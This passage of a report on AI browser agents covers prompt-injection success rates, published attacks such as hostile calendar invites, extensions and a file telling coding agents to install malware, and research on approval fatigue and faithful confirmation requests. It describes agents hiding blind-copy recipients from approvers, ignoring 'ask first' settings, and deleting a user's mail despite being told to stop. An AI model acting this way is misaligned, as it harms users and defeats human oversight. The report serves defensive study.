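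Comparisons within one version are more reliable, so the evidence is better that Opus 5 resisted these attacks more often than Sol. Even then, Anthropic warns that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because participants had targeted that model while developing the attacks.

The number of attempts also changes the result. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.0% for attackers with fifteen. On OpenAI's own test of attacks hidden in outside content, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, so 0.21% succeeded. That rate isn't comparable to Opus 5's 0.2% because the two tests used different attacks.

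The risk also depends on what the assistant is doing. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. The coding result alone would have been badly misleading about how the model handles websites.

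Tests also get harder over time. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that 8.0% of browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 1.4% with them. Without safeguards, 31.5% succeeded against the later Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may be weaker in some ways, but Anthropic had also replaced the test, so the gap between 8.0% and 31.5% doesn't measure how much weaker it is.

None of these rates is the chance that a particular user will suffer an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's results, which measure successful attacks in test environments. A user's risk also depends on how often they encounter attacks, and nobody has published a good estimate of that.

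### A small rate across many users

Even a low attack success rate can produce many victims when millions of people use the same browser. Suppose a million people each give an assistant one task a day, and one task in a thousand runs into an attack. At a success rate of 0.2%, two of those 1,000 daily attacks succeed, or about 730 a year. Each person's risk is below 0.1% a year, which many would accept.

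The user and attack numbers here are invented, and real use could be much heavier. In April, Google allowed AI Pro subscribers up to 20 auto browse tasks a day and Ultra subscribers up to 200.

With email, the attacker also decides how many attempts to make. Sending a message to a million mailboxes costs little. If AI assistants read it in 1% of those mailboxes, the attacker gets 10,000 attempts, and a 0.2% success rate would give 20 victims.

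Anthropic argues that its tests favour the attacker, who can adjust an attack to the exact test scenario and try it many times. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up her assistant, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. This argument is fair for an attack on one particular person but weaker for an attack on everyone who uses a popular browser, because the attacker can practise in the same browser with their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did.

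Scale also helps the defenders. An attack on thousands of mailboxes gives Google thousands of chances to detect it, and a fix protects every user. Gavish explains that Google keeps rules for its Workspace apps, such as which operations need confirmation, in a central system. Google can change those rules through configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

### Costly to attack, or still too dangerous?

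Google and OpenAI don't claim that they can eliminate prompt injection. Gavish writes that you don't "solve" it and move on, and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Google says it aims to use several layers of defence in Chrome to make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to cause harm, as quoted by 9to5Google. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) states the same goal for the Gemini models and acknowledges that no model is completely immune.

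In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% without safeguards to 0.08%. That is far lower than the rate for Opus 5 without safeguards, although Opus 5 is the much more resistant model. This is good evidence for layering safeguards, which mattered more in this test than the choice of model.

How well layers work together depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If a content scanner misses 5% of attacks, and a separate check on actions misses 5% of those, only 0.25% get through. An attacker who can practise against both will look for attacks that both miss, so more will get through. Google DeepMind found that some defences that did well against fixed attacks became much less effective once attackers adapted to them. One of these was spotlighting, which Chrome's planner also uses. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its testers refined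 their attacks with auto mode on. The zero result would be more convincing if they had.

Making an attack harder deters people only if the time and money it takes outweigh what they expect to gain. An attack may take weeks to develop, but the attacker can then use the same one on many people until someone fixes the flaw.

Critics doubt that a low rate is good enough. Kaspersky describes a broad consensus among researchers that prompt injection "has no reliable fix", and expects attackers to keep finding ways around each new filter. Vardanyan won't accept even a 1% failure rate. Darinor argues that the separation between websites now depends on the agent's defences against prompt injection, and thinks this should settle the debate about whether browser agents are ready.

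The critics have a better case about particular actions than when they demand zero risk, which taken literally would rule out email itself, since people also fall for fraudulent messages. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be fine for summaries of web pages, because a misleading summary does little harm and the user can check it. But she can't take back a bank statement once the assistant has sent it to a stranger. For mail and money, it makes sense to add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, such as ordinary code that holds every outgoing message until she approves it. That would also catch some mistakes that happen without an attacker, which better defences against injection wouldn't prevent.

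### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

The calendar attacks by Nassi and colleagues and by Miggo were demonstrations, and researchers have published many more. In June, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security firm LayerX had got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had compromised AI agents within ten days. One target was Anthropic's Chrome extension.

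*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a September demonstration of how a malicious browser extension could manipulate the assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The user would first have to install the extension, so this is harder to carry out than sending an invitation. But a defence that only looks for hostile text on web pages might not detect it.

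These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible on the versions tested, but not how often criminals use them. Developers have since fixed some of the flaws, and Atlas no longer exists.

The case closest to real harm involved coding agents. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported in October that the security company Forever Security had found a malicious file on a customer's computer. It contained instructions for an AI agent to install malware and steal session tokens, the data that keeps a user signed in. Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The researchers think a browser picked up the file from a compromised website, but they couldn't confirm this. They later reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

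There is evidence of a real attempt against an AI agent, but none of these reports documents a user who lost data or money because someone attacked her browser assistant. Such attacks may still be rare, since Auto browse has reached only paying subscribers in two countries and criminals may still earn more from ordinary fraudulent emails. Or victims may not notice them. If an assistant forwarded a bank statement to a stranger, the mail service would record a normal message from a signed-in user, and she might never connect it with an invitation she hadn't opened.

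## Do people check what they approve?

Chrome can hold an email until the user confirms it, but this prevents her from sending it to the wrong person only if she reads the address before she clicks. People who see many requests tend to start approving them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this in users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, who click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

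Habituation is a related effect, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it unchanged. Even a well-rested user can click through a familiar box without noticing that this request is different. Browser security warnings had this problem before AI assistants did. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) summarize decades of research showing that warnings fail when people are used to them or misunderstand them, and work better when they are clear and accurate. They add that a browser warning concerns something the user was doing herself, whereas a confirmation may be her only view of what the agent is about to do.

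### Approval rates for a coding agent

The largest published figures come from coding rather than browser use. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These requests concern commands and files on a developer's computer, and a developer may get dozens or hundreds of them a day.

This rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were wrong. How users avoid the requests is more revealing. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off all permission requests at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

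Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the real one in one request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands.

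The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, although testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 requests sooner, which would exaggerate the drop. Fatigue can't explain why five in six approved the command early on. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had none of their own files to lose, so people may take more care with their own mail. Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in manual approval looking weak. Even if real users did several times better than 13.6%, they could still miss half the dangerous requests.

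Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may prefer manual approval for risky work, as Anthropic recommends.

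Repetition seems to affect people over longer periods too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how people review code changes proposed by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more often over time and 35% less often. Some of the increase may reflect justified trust in the agents, but the reviewers' comments point more towards habituation.

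Some requests are also hard to judge however carefully someone reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, for instance showing a command but not what it would do to the files. Requests in a browser can be easier to understand, since most people know what "Send this email to Ruth?" means, but one wrong letter in Ruth's address is harder to spot than a command that deletes a disk.

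### Requests about mail, money and calendars

No published study appears to measure how often people catch a wrong date or recipient when a browser assistant asks them to confirm an event or email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest. In its scripted simulation, participants who did not work in software supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

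One group of 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which were unrequested. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and took 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight of the required actions and left the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, for the people to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions.

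| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about all 18 actions | Approved when asked about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% |
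| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% |

People mostly approved the call to the airport and mostly refused the public post. If they had all clicked without reading, they would have approved everything at about the same rate, so many of them were reading and judging. An approval isn't always a mistake, since some people may have liked the idea of travel insurance. More worryingly, about a third let the assistant read private messages that had nothing to do with the task.

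The script included a calendar entry for the trip, a corrected event time, a reply to a dinner host and a meeting invitation to a colleague. All of these were correct, so we can't tell from the study whether anyone would have noticed if one had been for the wrong evening. The participants also had no real money or mail at stake.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information, they chose whether the assistant should always act, ask first or never act. They chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. After adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who decided on all 18. But participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a user's sense of control is poor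 evidence that a confirmation protects them.

### Supervising an agent on the web

People seem to check an action when an agent stops and asks about it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. Every website contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked about it. The rest of the time, they tended to accept the agent's choices unless something unexpected happened.

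Supervision often helped. With the ticked box, 80% of people avoided the trap when supervising the agent, against 33% when working alone. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its figures show ten, with four unchanged and two worse. Part of the benefit came from people abandoning a task when the agent did something odd. People also narrowed their attention to the agent's path, and several never looked at the products it had passed over. Eight supervised tasks in an hour-long session can't show how people behave after months of use.

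In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a research system that lets people edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve actions that can't be undone. They ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People could use the controls to correct only the errors they noticed.

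Errors are hardest to catch when the result looks plausible. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects, partly because their checks were too general to expose them. An email that gives the date of the cancelled workshop would be a hidden defect, since it looks like a correct email.

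### Approving a plan or approving each step

People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests, perhaps because a plan comes up once, while they are still thinking about what they want. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. Users may often reject a plan because they have thought of a better idea, so the gap doesn't measure how much better they are at finding errors in plans.

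In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based supervision, but participants' success in stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. The researchers also found that people's interventions depended on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

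Approving a plan still can't replace confirming the later actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. For the "Add event" Skill, those details are the date and the recipient.

### What it costs to read everything

Suppose one request in 1,000 is wrong and each request takes five seconds to read. A user who reads all 1,000 spends about 83 minutes to stop one error. A user who reads a random one in five spends only about 17 minutes per 1,000 requests, but she stops only one error in five. She still spends about 83 minutes for each error she stops, because skipping requests at random reduces the number of errors she catches by the same proportion as her reading time.

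Whether 83 minutes is too much depends on the error. Most people would gladly spend that time to keep a bank statement from reaching a stranger, but not to correct a private reminder. An assistant that asks about every action makes the user spend the same time on both errors.

Now suppose the browser asks about only 100 of the 1,000 actions, and these include nine in ten of the errors. A user can read all 100 requests in about eight minutes. This user stops more than four times as many errors as one who reads a fifth of 1,000 requests, and spends half the time. The remaining one in ten errors goes through without a request.

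In general, the share of errors stopped is the share the browser asks about multiplied by the share of those the user notices. Anthropic's test gives a rough idea of the trade-off. If people noticed 5% of dangerous actions when asked constantly and 17% when asked less often, asking less often would stop more of them as long as the browser still asked about at least 30%. The figures for browsers are unknown, but a browser can become safer by asking less often, provided it recognises which actions matter.

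*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the reviewer's attention as a limited resource, and warns that an attacker can flood the reviewer with requests. A hostile page might lead an assistant through a series of harmless forms, each needing approval, before the one that sends out private data. This attack is easier when the browser requires approval for every action.

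Yan's results suggest that asking users to approve fewer actions has limited benefit. People who decided on ten actions blocked no more of the unrequested ones than people who decided on 18. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so there was little fatigue to reduce. Asking less often can help users stay attentive, but they still need to know what would make an action wrong.

### The twentieth run of a saved prompt

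Saved prompts are especially likely to cause habituation because they produce nearly the same requests each time. Each run of the "Add event" Skill should lead to two requests, so a user will have seen 50 after 25 runs. At that point, Anthropic's testers were refusing only about 5% of dangerous commands. The user's requests would be spread over weeks or months instead of one session, so she may stay more attentive than the testers did. But the requests look alike and the earlier ones were probably fine, so she may still stop checking them.

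A run of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the Skill made a mistake on 3% of pages, it would still have a 54% chance of handling twenty pages without a mistake. Those pages may also have been easy, each with a single date and no other email address. The workshop page differs in its dates and email addresses, which the user has stopped reading.

Yan suggests a way to make unusual requests stand out. After a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person but still asks about new recipients. Emails to Ruth would then go out without a request, while an email to the bookings desk would trigger one. So would an email to Ruth's address with a letter missing, which a person might overlook, because the software compares every character. The rule wouldn't catch the wrong date, and it would let a hostile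 page put private text in a message to Ruth, so it suits workshop notices better than a mailbox that contains medical letters.

Yan also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would save clicks for a private calendar event. It would be a poor replacement for confirmation before an email, because a user looking at something else would miss the countdown and the email would be sent.

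### Watching the task

Under a heading about important and sensitive tasks, Google calls monitoring the most important protection, so it doesn't expect people to watch every routine task, such as comparing laptops. But it also limits how many tasks Gemini can perform at the same time, which implies that Gemini can run more than one, and nobody can watch several tabs closely at once.

People who use agents seem not to want to watch them work. Eight of the twelve people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they would like to leave the system running and review its work later, largely because it was slow. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little real-time monitoring, and their most visible form of oversight was reviewing the result. One software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely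 defeats the purpose of using one. Another admitted to often approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

Watching also gives the user very little time to intervene. If Gemini types the wrong address and clicks "Send" a second later, she has to notice the mistake and press "Stop" within that second. A confirmation holds the email until she answers. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

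Watching Gemini work is better for catching problems that develop over several steps, such as a search for the wrong city or a visit to an unfamiliar site. It can also catch an action for which Chrome should have shown a confirmation request but didn't. For a single email or invitation, reading the confirmation request is the stronger protection, and Google's advice to review those requests closely is more practical than its advice to watch. Watching as well may be worth the time for tasks that involve private mail or money, but auto browse then saves the user little attention, though it still saves typing.

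### Checking afterwards

Google's help page points users to the marked entries in Chrome's history and to Gemini Apps Activity, which keeps their chats with Gemini. Chrome's history lists sites, so it can show that Gemini opened Gmail but not who received an email. If Gemini sent the email through the connected Gmail app, it didn't use a web page, so the history may have no entry. Users can delete both records, and anyone who routinely clears their browsing history will also lose the marked entries.

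The accounts themselves hold better evidence. The sent folder shows the actual recipients and text of each email, and the calendar shows the date and guests of each event. A work log, which lists the steps the agent reports taking, can help explain how an error happened but shouldn't replace checking the accounts. In the pizza task, one participant read in Magentic-UI's log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held two.

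Better logs may not solve this. After studying the first log, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another twelve people. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In the researchers' earlier tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

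*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who checks only after the consequential change has been made is not a meaningful control. A later check can't undo an email already sent to a stranger, but it can prevent the same mistake next time, which matters most for saved prompts. If the event Skill runs every week with a letter missing from Ruth's address, a user who looks through her sent folder once a month will find the mistake after four or five emails.

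## Does the confirmation show what will really happen?

Someone who reads every request can still approve the wrong action if the request misdescribes it. Suppose the "Add event" Skill has run on the workshop page, and Chrome asks, "Email the workshop details to Ruth?" If the user approves but the recipient field in Gmail contains the bookings desk's address, the email goes there, and the user could not have known that from the request. A confirmation avoids this problem if its text comes from the action the browser will execute, rather than from the model's or the page's description of it.

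### Where the text comes from

The simplest way to produce the confirmation question about Ruth is to have the planner write it, since the planner is the model that just proposed the email. But if the planner misread the page or followed a hostile instruction, its question will often repeat the mistake. For example, if it mistook the bookings address for Ruth's, its question will describe the email as going to Ruth.

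The confirmation's text can also come from the page, such as the label on the button Gemini is about to click. The site's author chooses that label, which may be vague, like "Done", or false.

The safest source for the confirmation's details is the pending action itself. Ordinary code can read the recipients and message from the fields that the click will submit. This is easiest through a connected app, as is recognising an action.

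Security researchers have shown that attackers can make an approval request misdescribe the pending action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much it matters whether the agent or software writes the text that the approver sees. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to her boss, and the agent secretly adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description mentions only the boss, while a card that software builds from the actual request lists both addresses. All 15 language models tested as approvers approved the description and refused the card.

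They also replayed 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from a public benchmark, using an agent that gave false descriptions of its actions. A simulated approver compared either the agent's description or the card with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the description and 3% of the time with the card. The attacks that succeeded with the card used actions that the system allowed without asking. No people took part in any of these tests, so the results measure how much useful information each version contains, not how often a person would notice it.

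The language models also refused 16% of harmless requests when shown the card, compared with none when shown the description. Most of these refusals happened because the test emails contained placeholder text, which the card displayed and the description left out. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%.

Putting the agent's explanation next to the facts can undo the benefit of the card. Attacks on a simulated approver that trusted the agent's words succeeded 54% of the time even with the card, because the explanation was still on it. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. The 15 language models weren't misled this way, but people in a hurry may be, since a line like "Email to Ruth" is quicker to read than an address.

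The term "consent integrity", which Irshad and colleagues trace to a paper by Weng on coding agents, means that an approval reflects the true action and not the agent's account of it. Payment law has a similar rule. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European standards for remote payments link the customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. A code for paying a plumber €20 therefore can't authorise a payment of €2,000 to someone else.

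### The Verifiable Action Card

In September 2026 Irshad and colleagues applied this principle to AI browsers with the Verifiable Action Card, which they built into a working browser. It has five parts:

1. The browser marks which text came from the user and which came from the page.
2. Before an action that may be hard to undo, ordinary code reads the true action from the form, including the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload.
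3. The browser shows these details in its own interface, which the page can't alter, and makes refusal the default.
4. The browser raises the risk level if the user never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if she asked only for information and the agent is about to change something.
5. At the moment of execution, the browser checks that the recipient and amount still match what the user approved, and stops the action if they don't.

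If Gemini addressed the workshop email to the bookings desk, the card would show that address even if Gemini described the email as going to Ruth. The card would also show a warning, because the address came from the page and is not in the Skill. If the page replaced the address after the user approved it, the last check would stop the email.

The card would probably show the same warning for Ruth's real address, because the Skill gives only her name and the check looks for the address or its domain in the user's instruction. A warning that appeared on every run would soon stop being useful. Adding Ruth's full address to the Skill would remove the warning for her real address and keep the one about the bookings desk.

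The card also treats everything in a saved prompt as coming from the user. If she mistyped Ruth's address in the Skill, the wrong address would count as her own choice and get the lighter confirmation meant for low-risk actions. The same would happen with an outside address in a prompt she copied from a forum. The card would still show the address, but without a warning.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without confirmation, attacks succeeded 78% of the time overall, ranging from 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for a model with only seven trials. The paper's introduction gives the lowest rate as 80%, but its results table has 68%. With the card, no attacks succeeded. The browser completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmation, and the card wrongly blocked no legitimate tasks.

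When the confirmation took its text from the page's labels, 72% of attacks still succeeded, which was almost as bad as having no confirmation. Removing the marks that separate the user's text from the page's did not change the card's attack rate, so most of the protection seems to come from reading the true action and displaying it safely.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Irshad and colleagues wrote all 24 scenarios themselves and their approver was a simple program that refused every request with a raised risk level. The result shows that the card flagged the attacks that reached it, but a person might have approved some of them anyway. The absence of false blocks also partly reflects the test design, because the legitimate tasks either had no outside recipient or used details the user had supplied. A request such as "Email the details to Ruth", which doesn't include her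 address, would have been a harder test.

Irshad and colleagues call their five main models open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is not. Two of the five account for 248 of the 293 trials. A small run with GPT-4.1 gave similar results, but all the tests used the same browser agent.

The card would also need more fields before it could protect a mailbox or calendar. It has room for one recipient, one amount and one file, so it might show only one of an email's several recipients. It doesn't display the text of a message or the date of an event, so the user wouldn't see the wrong workshop date. The card may not appear at all on some sites, because it is triggered mainly by signs such as a form submission or a "submit" button. A "Send" button that works differently might not trigger it.

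Some software for building agents does not check, when it executes an action, that the action is still the one the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues could test this check in eight approval mechanisms from such software. In four, someone with access to the paused task could change the action after the user had approved it. None of the eight mechanisms came from a consumer browser.

### What a request should show

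For an email or an event, a faithful request needs more than a name and a verb:

| | What the request should show | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The account that will send it | A Skill may use the work account on one computer and a private one on another |
| Email | Every recipient's full address, including copies and blind copies | A name can hide a misspelt or unfamiliar address |
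| Email | The subject and full text, including quoted messages | Private text may sit below the new message |
| Email | Each attachment and where its contents came from | An ordinary file name can hide private data |
| Event | Every invitee, and whether the calendar will email them | A new event can disclose information to outsiders |
| Event | The date, start and end times, and time zone | A guest abroad may join at the wrong hour |
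| Event | Recurrence | One approval could create a meeting every week |
| Event | The title, location, description and links | Guests may receive all of this text |
| Event | The calendar and its visibility | Colleagues may be able to read a private entry |

The request should also mark the details that came from the page. For the workshop email, it might look like this:

- **From:** your work account
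- **To:** bookings@example.net (from this page; you have never written to this address)
- **Text:** "The workshop is on 14 January at 6 p.m. in Room 2." (details from this page)
- **Attachments:** none

The user can now see that the email isn't going to Ruth. The wrong date is harder to catch, because the request correctly reports that the email will say 14 January. The note that the date came from the page might prompt her to check it. A warning that the page contains two dates would help more, but only a model could reliably recognise that one date replaces the other. The browser should keep such a warning separate from facts read by ordinary code.

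Marking the source also gets harder when the model rewrites what it has read. If Gemini turns "14 January" into "next Thursday", a search for matching words won't connect the two. Irshad and colleagues leave better tracing to future work.

A request that shows a whole email may not fit on a phone screen. Kodathala and colleagues' card lists every recipient in its title, flags anyone the user hasn't written to before, and shortens long text, with a button to expand it. Leaving details out altogether is riskier. In one of their simulations, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the request showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% for the full card, because the shorter version hid extra recipients and the text of emails.

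Sometimes a confirmation that shows the exact action still doesn't give the user the evidence she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv" and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell that the file breaks her instruction unless she knows how the agent made it.

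The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse such requests in email, calendar, document and purchasing tasks. Each person saw one of four versions and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
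| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user still has to judge whether this breaks her instruction.

More information seems to have helped, though people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. The estimated reduction, adjusted for differences between tasks, was about eight percentage points, but the data also fit a reduction of 20 points or an increase of four. Each version had only 20 participants. They also saw far more unsafe requests than a browser user would, which may have made them more suspicious.

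The stated consequence must also be correct. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring software, which tracks where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Users who relied on it would get no help with the violations it missed.

The fuller versions took about twice as long to judge as the short description, so a browser that showed every detail of every action could make approval fatigue worse. Full requests make the most sense for emails and events with guests, while a private reminder needs little more than a title, a date and a time.

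### What current products show

Some of Google's products show the user much of what she needs to decide. In Google's example of deleting Saturday's events, the Gemini app lists the events before asking for confirmation, so the user can notice one she had forgotten.

When Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, creates an event, it first shows the user a draft with the attendees, title, start time, duration, time zone and description, according to Google's *Extend the assistant with actions*. The user can correct any of these before clicking "Send". If the assistant then sends exactly those fields to Calendar, the draft is an accurate and nearly complete confirmation. It doesn't show whether the event repeats or who can see it, so the user would have to check those in Calendar.

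A product can also make careful review easy to skip. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* tells users to review each task and tap "Decline" or "Confirm", but users can also tap "Confirm all". If the tasks were an email to Ruth and another to the bookings desk, a single tap could approve both.

Google tells auto browse users to "review and confirm any sensitive steps". It doesn't appear to have published a list of the details these confirmation requests show, or to have said whether Gemini writes them. Before approving an email, a user can switch to the task's tab and read the draft in Gmail, including any copied recipients. Checking the page is less reliable on an unfamiliar site, because the site controls what its page shows.

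### An enforced pause and "ask me first"

Chrome doesn't enforce the instructions in a Skill. If a user who doesn't trust the built-in confirmations adds "Ask me before you send anything" to her Skill, the model may still overlook that instruction or treat her running the Skill as permission to send. With an enforced pause, software holds the email until she approves it, whatever the model does.

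It can be hard to tell which kind of pause a product has. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval" for a connected email service, but Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and its request to the service was marked as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm, but the setting seemed to mean that Claude would ask every time. A user could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

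Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions and no opportunity to approve or deny actions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which used a remote browser. ChatGPT needed permission to use Gmail in the ordinary chat mode, but not to open it in agent mode. OpenAI had trained its agent to ask before risky actions, so it might still have asked before sending an email, but that would have depended on the model and not on a setting the user controlled.

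A website's own consent screen can't guarantee that a person made the decision either, because the agent can click "Approve". Hossen (2026) therefore proposes, in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, that the website check each request against what the user's task authorised.

Hossen also compared written instructions with enforced checks. The user asked an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise a page, and text on that page led the agent to grant another company's app access to her account. Without a defence, the agent granted access in all ten runs. Hossen then added a written instruction that only the user's task could authorise access, and the agent still granted it in seven of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 93%. On a version of the pages with more obvious labels, the agent given the same instruction granted access in only one of ten runs, so the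 instruction's effectiveness depended heavily on how the pages presented the request.

The check on the website was much more reliable. Across two models and two kinds of request, the agent tried to complete the unauthorised action in all 70 runs, and the website rejected it every time. It also accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. These results assume that the website can identify when an agent is acting and has a correct list of what the user authorised. Browsers don't currently send ordinary websites such a list.

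The page still influenced the agent after the action was blocked. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs that involved a consent screen, the agent's final answer recommended that the user approve the access herself. The browser should tell the user directly that the website rejected the request, because the model's summary may pass on the attacker's instruction.

Written instructions are still useful when ordinary code can't recognise that a question is needed. Code can hold every outgoing email, but it can't detect that a workshop has moved, so it is worth telling the "Add event" Skill to ask about a second date.

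## Who is responsible for what the agent does?

Google holds the user responsible if Gemini emails Ruth the wrong date. On its help page for auto browse, Google tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". It makes no exception for mistakes that Chrome's safeguards should have caught.

### What users agree to

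OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a section on dots, its always-on agents, and "related agentic features". Users are responsible for what these features do and for any content they share. Users must also supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing actions and messages. For purchases, users must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

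Google only advises people to monitor important tasks, but OpenAI's terms require supervision. Someone who lets a dot answer mail overnight and never reads what it sent may be breaking those terms, even though the main attraction of an always-on agent is that it works unattended.

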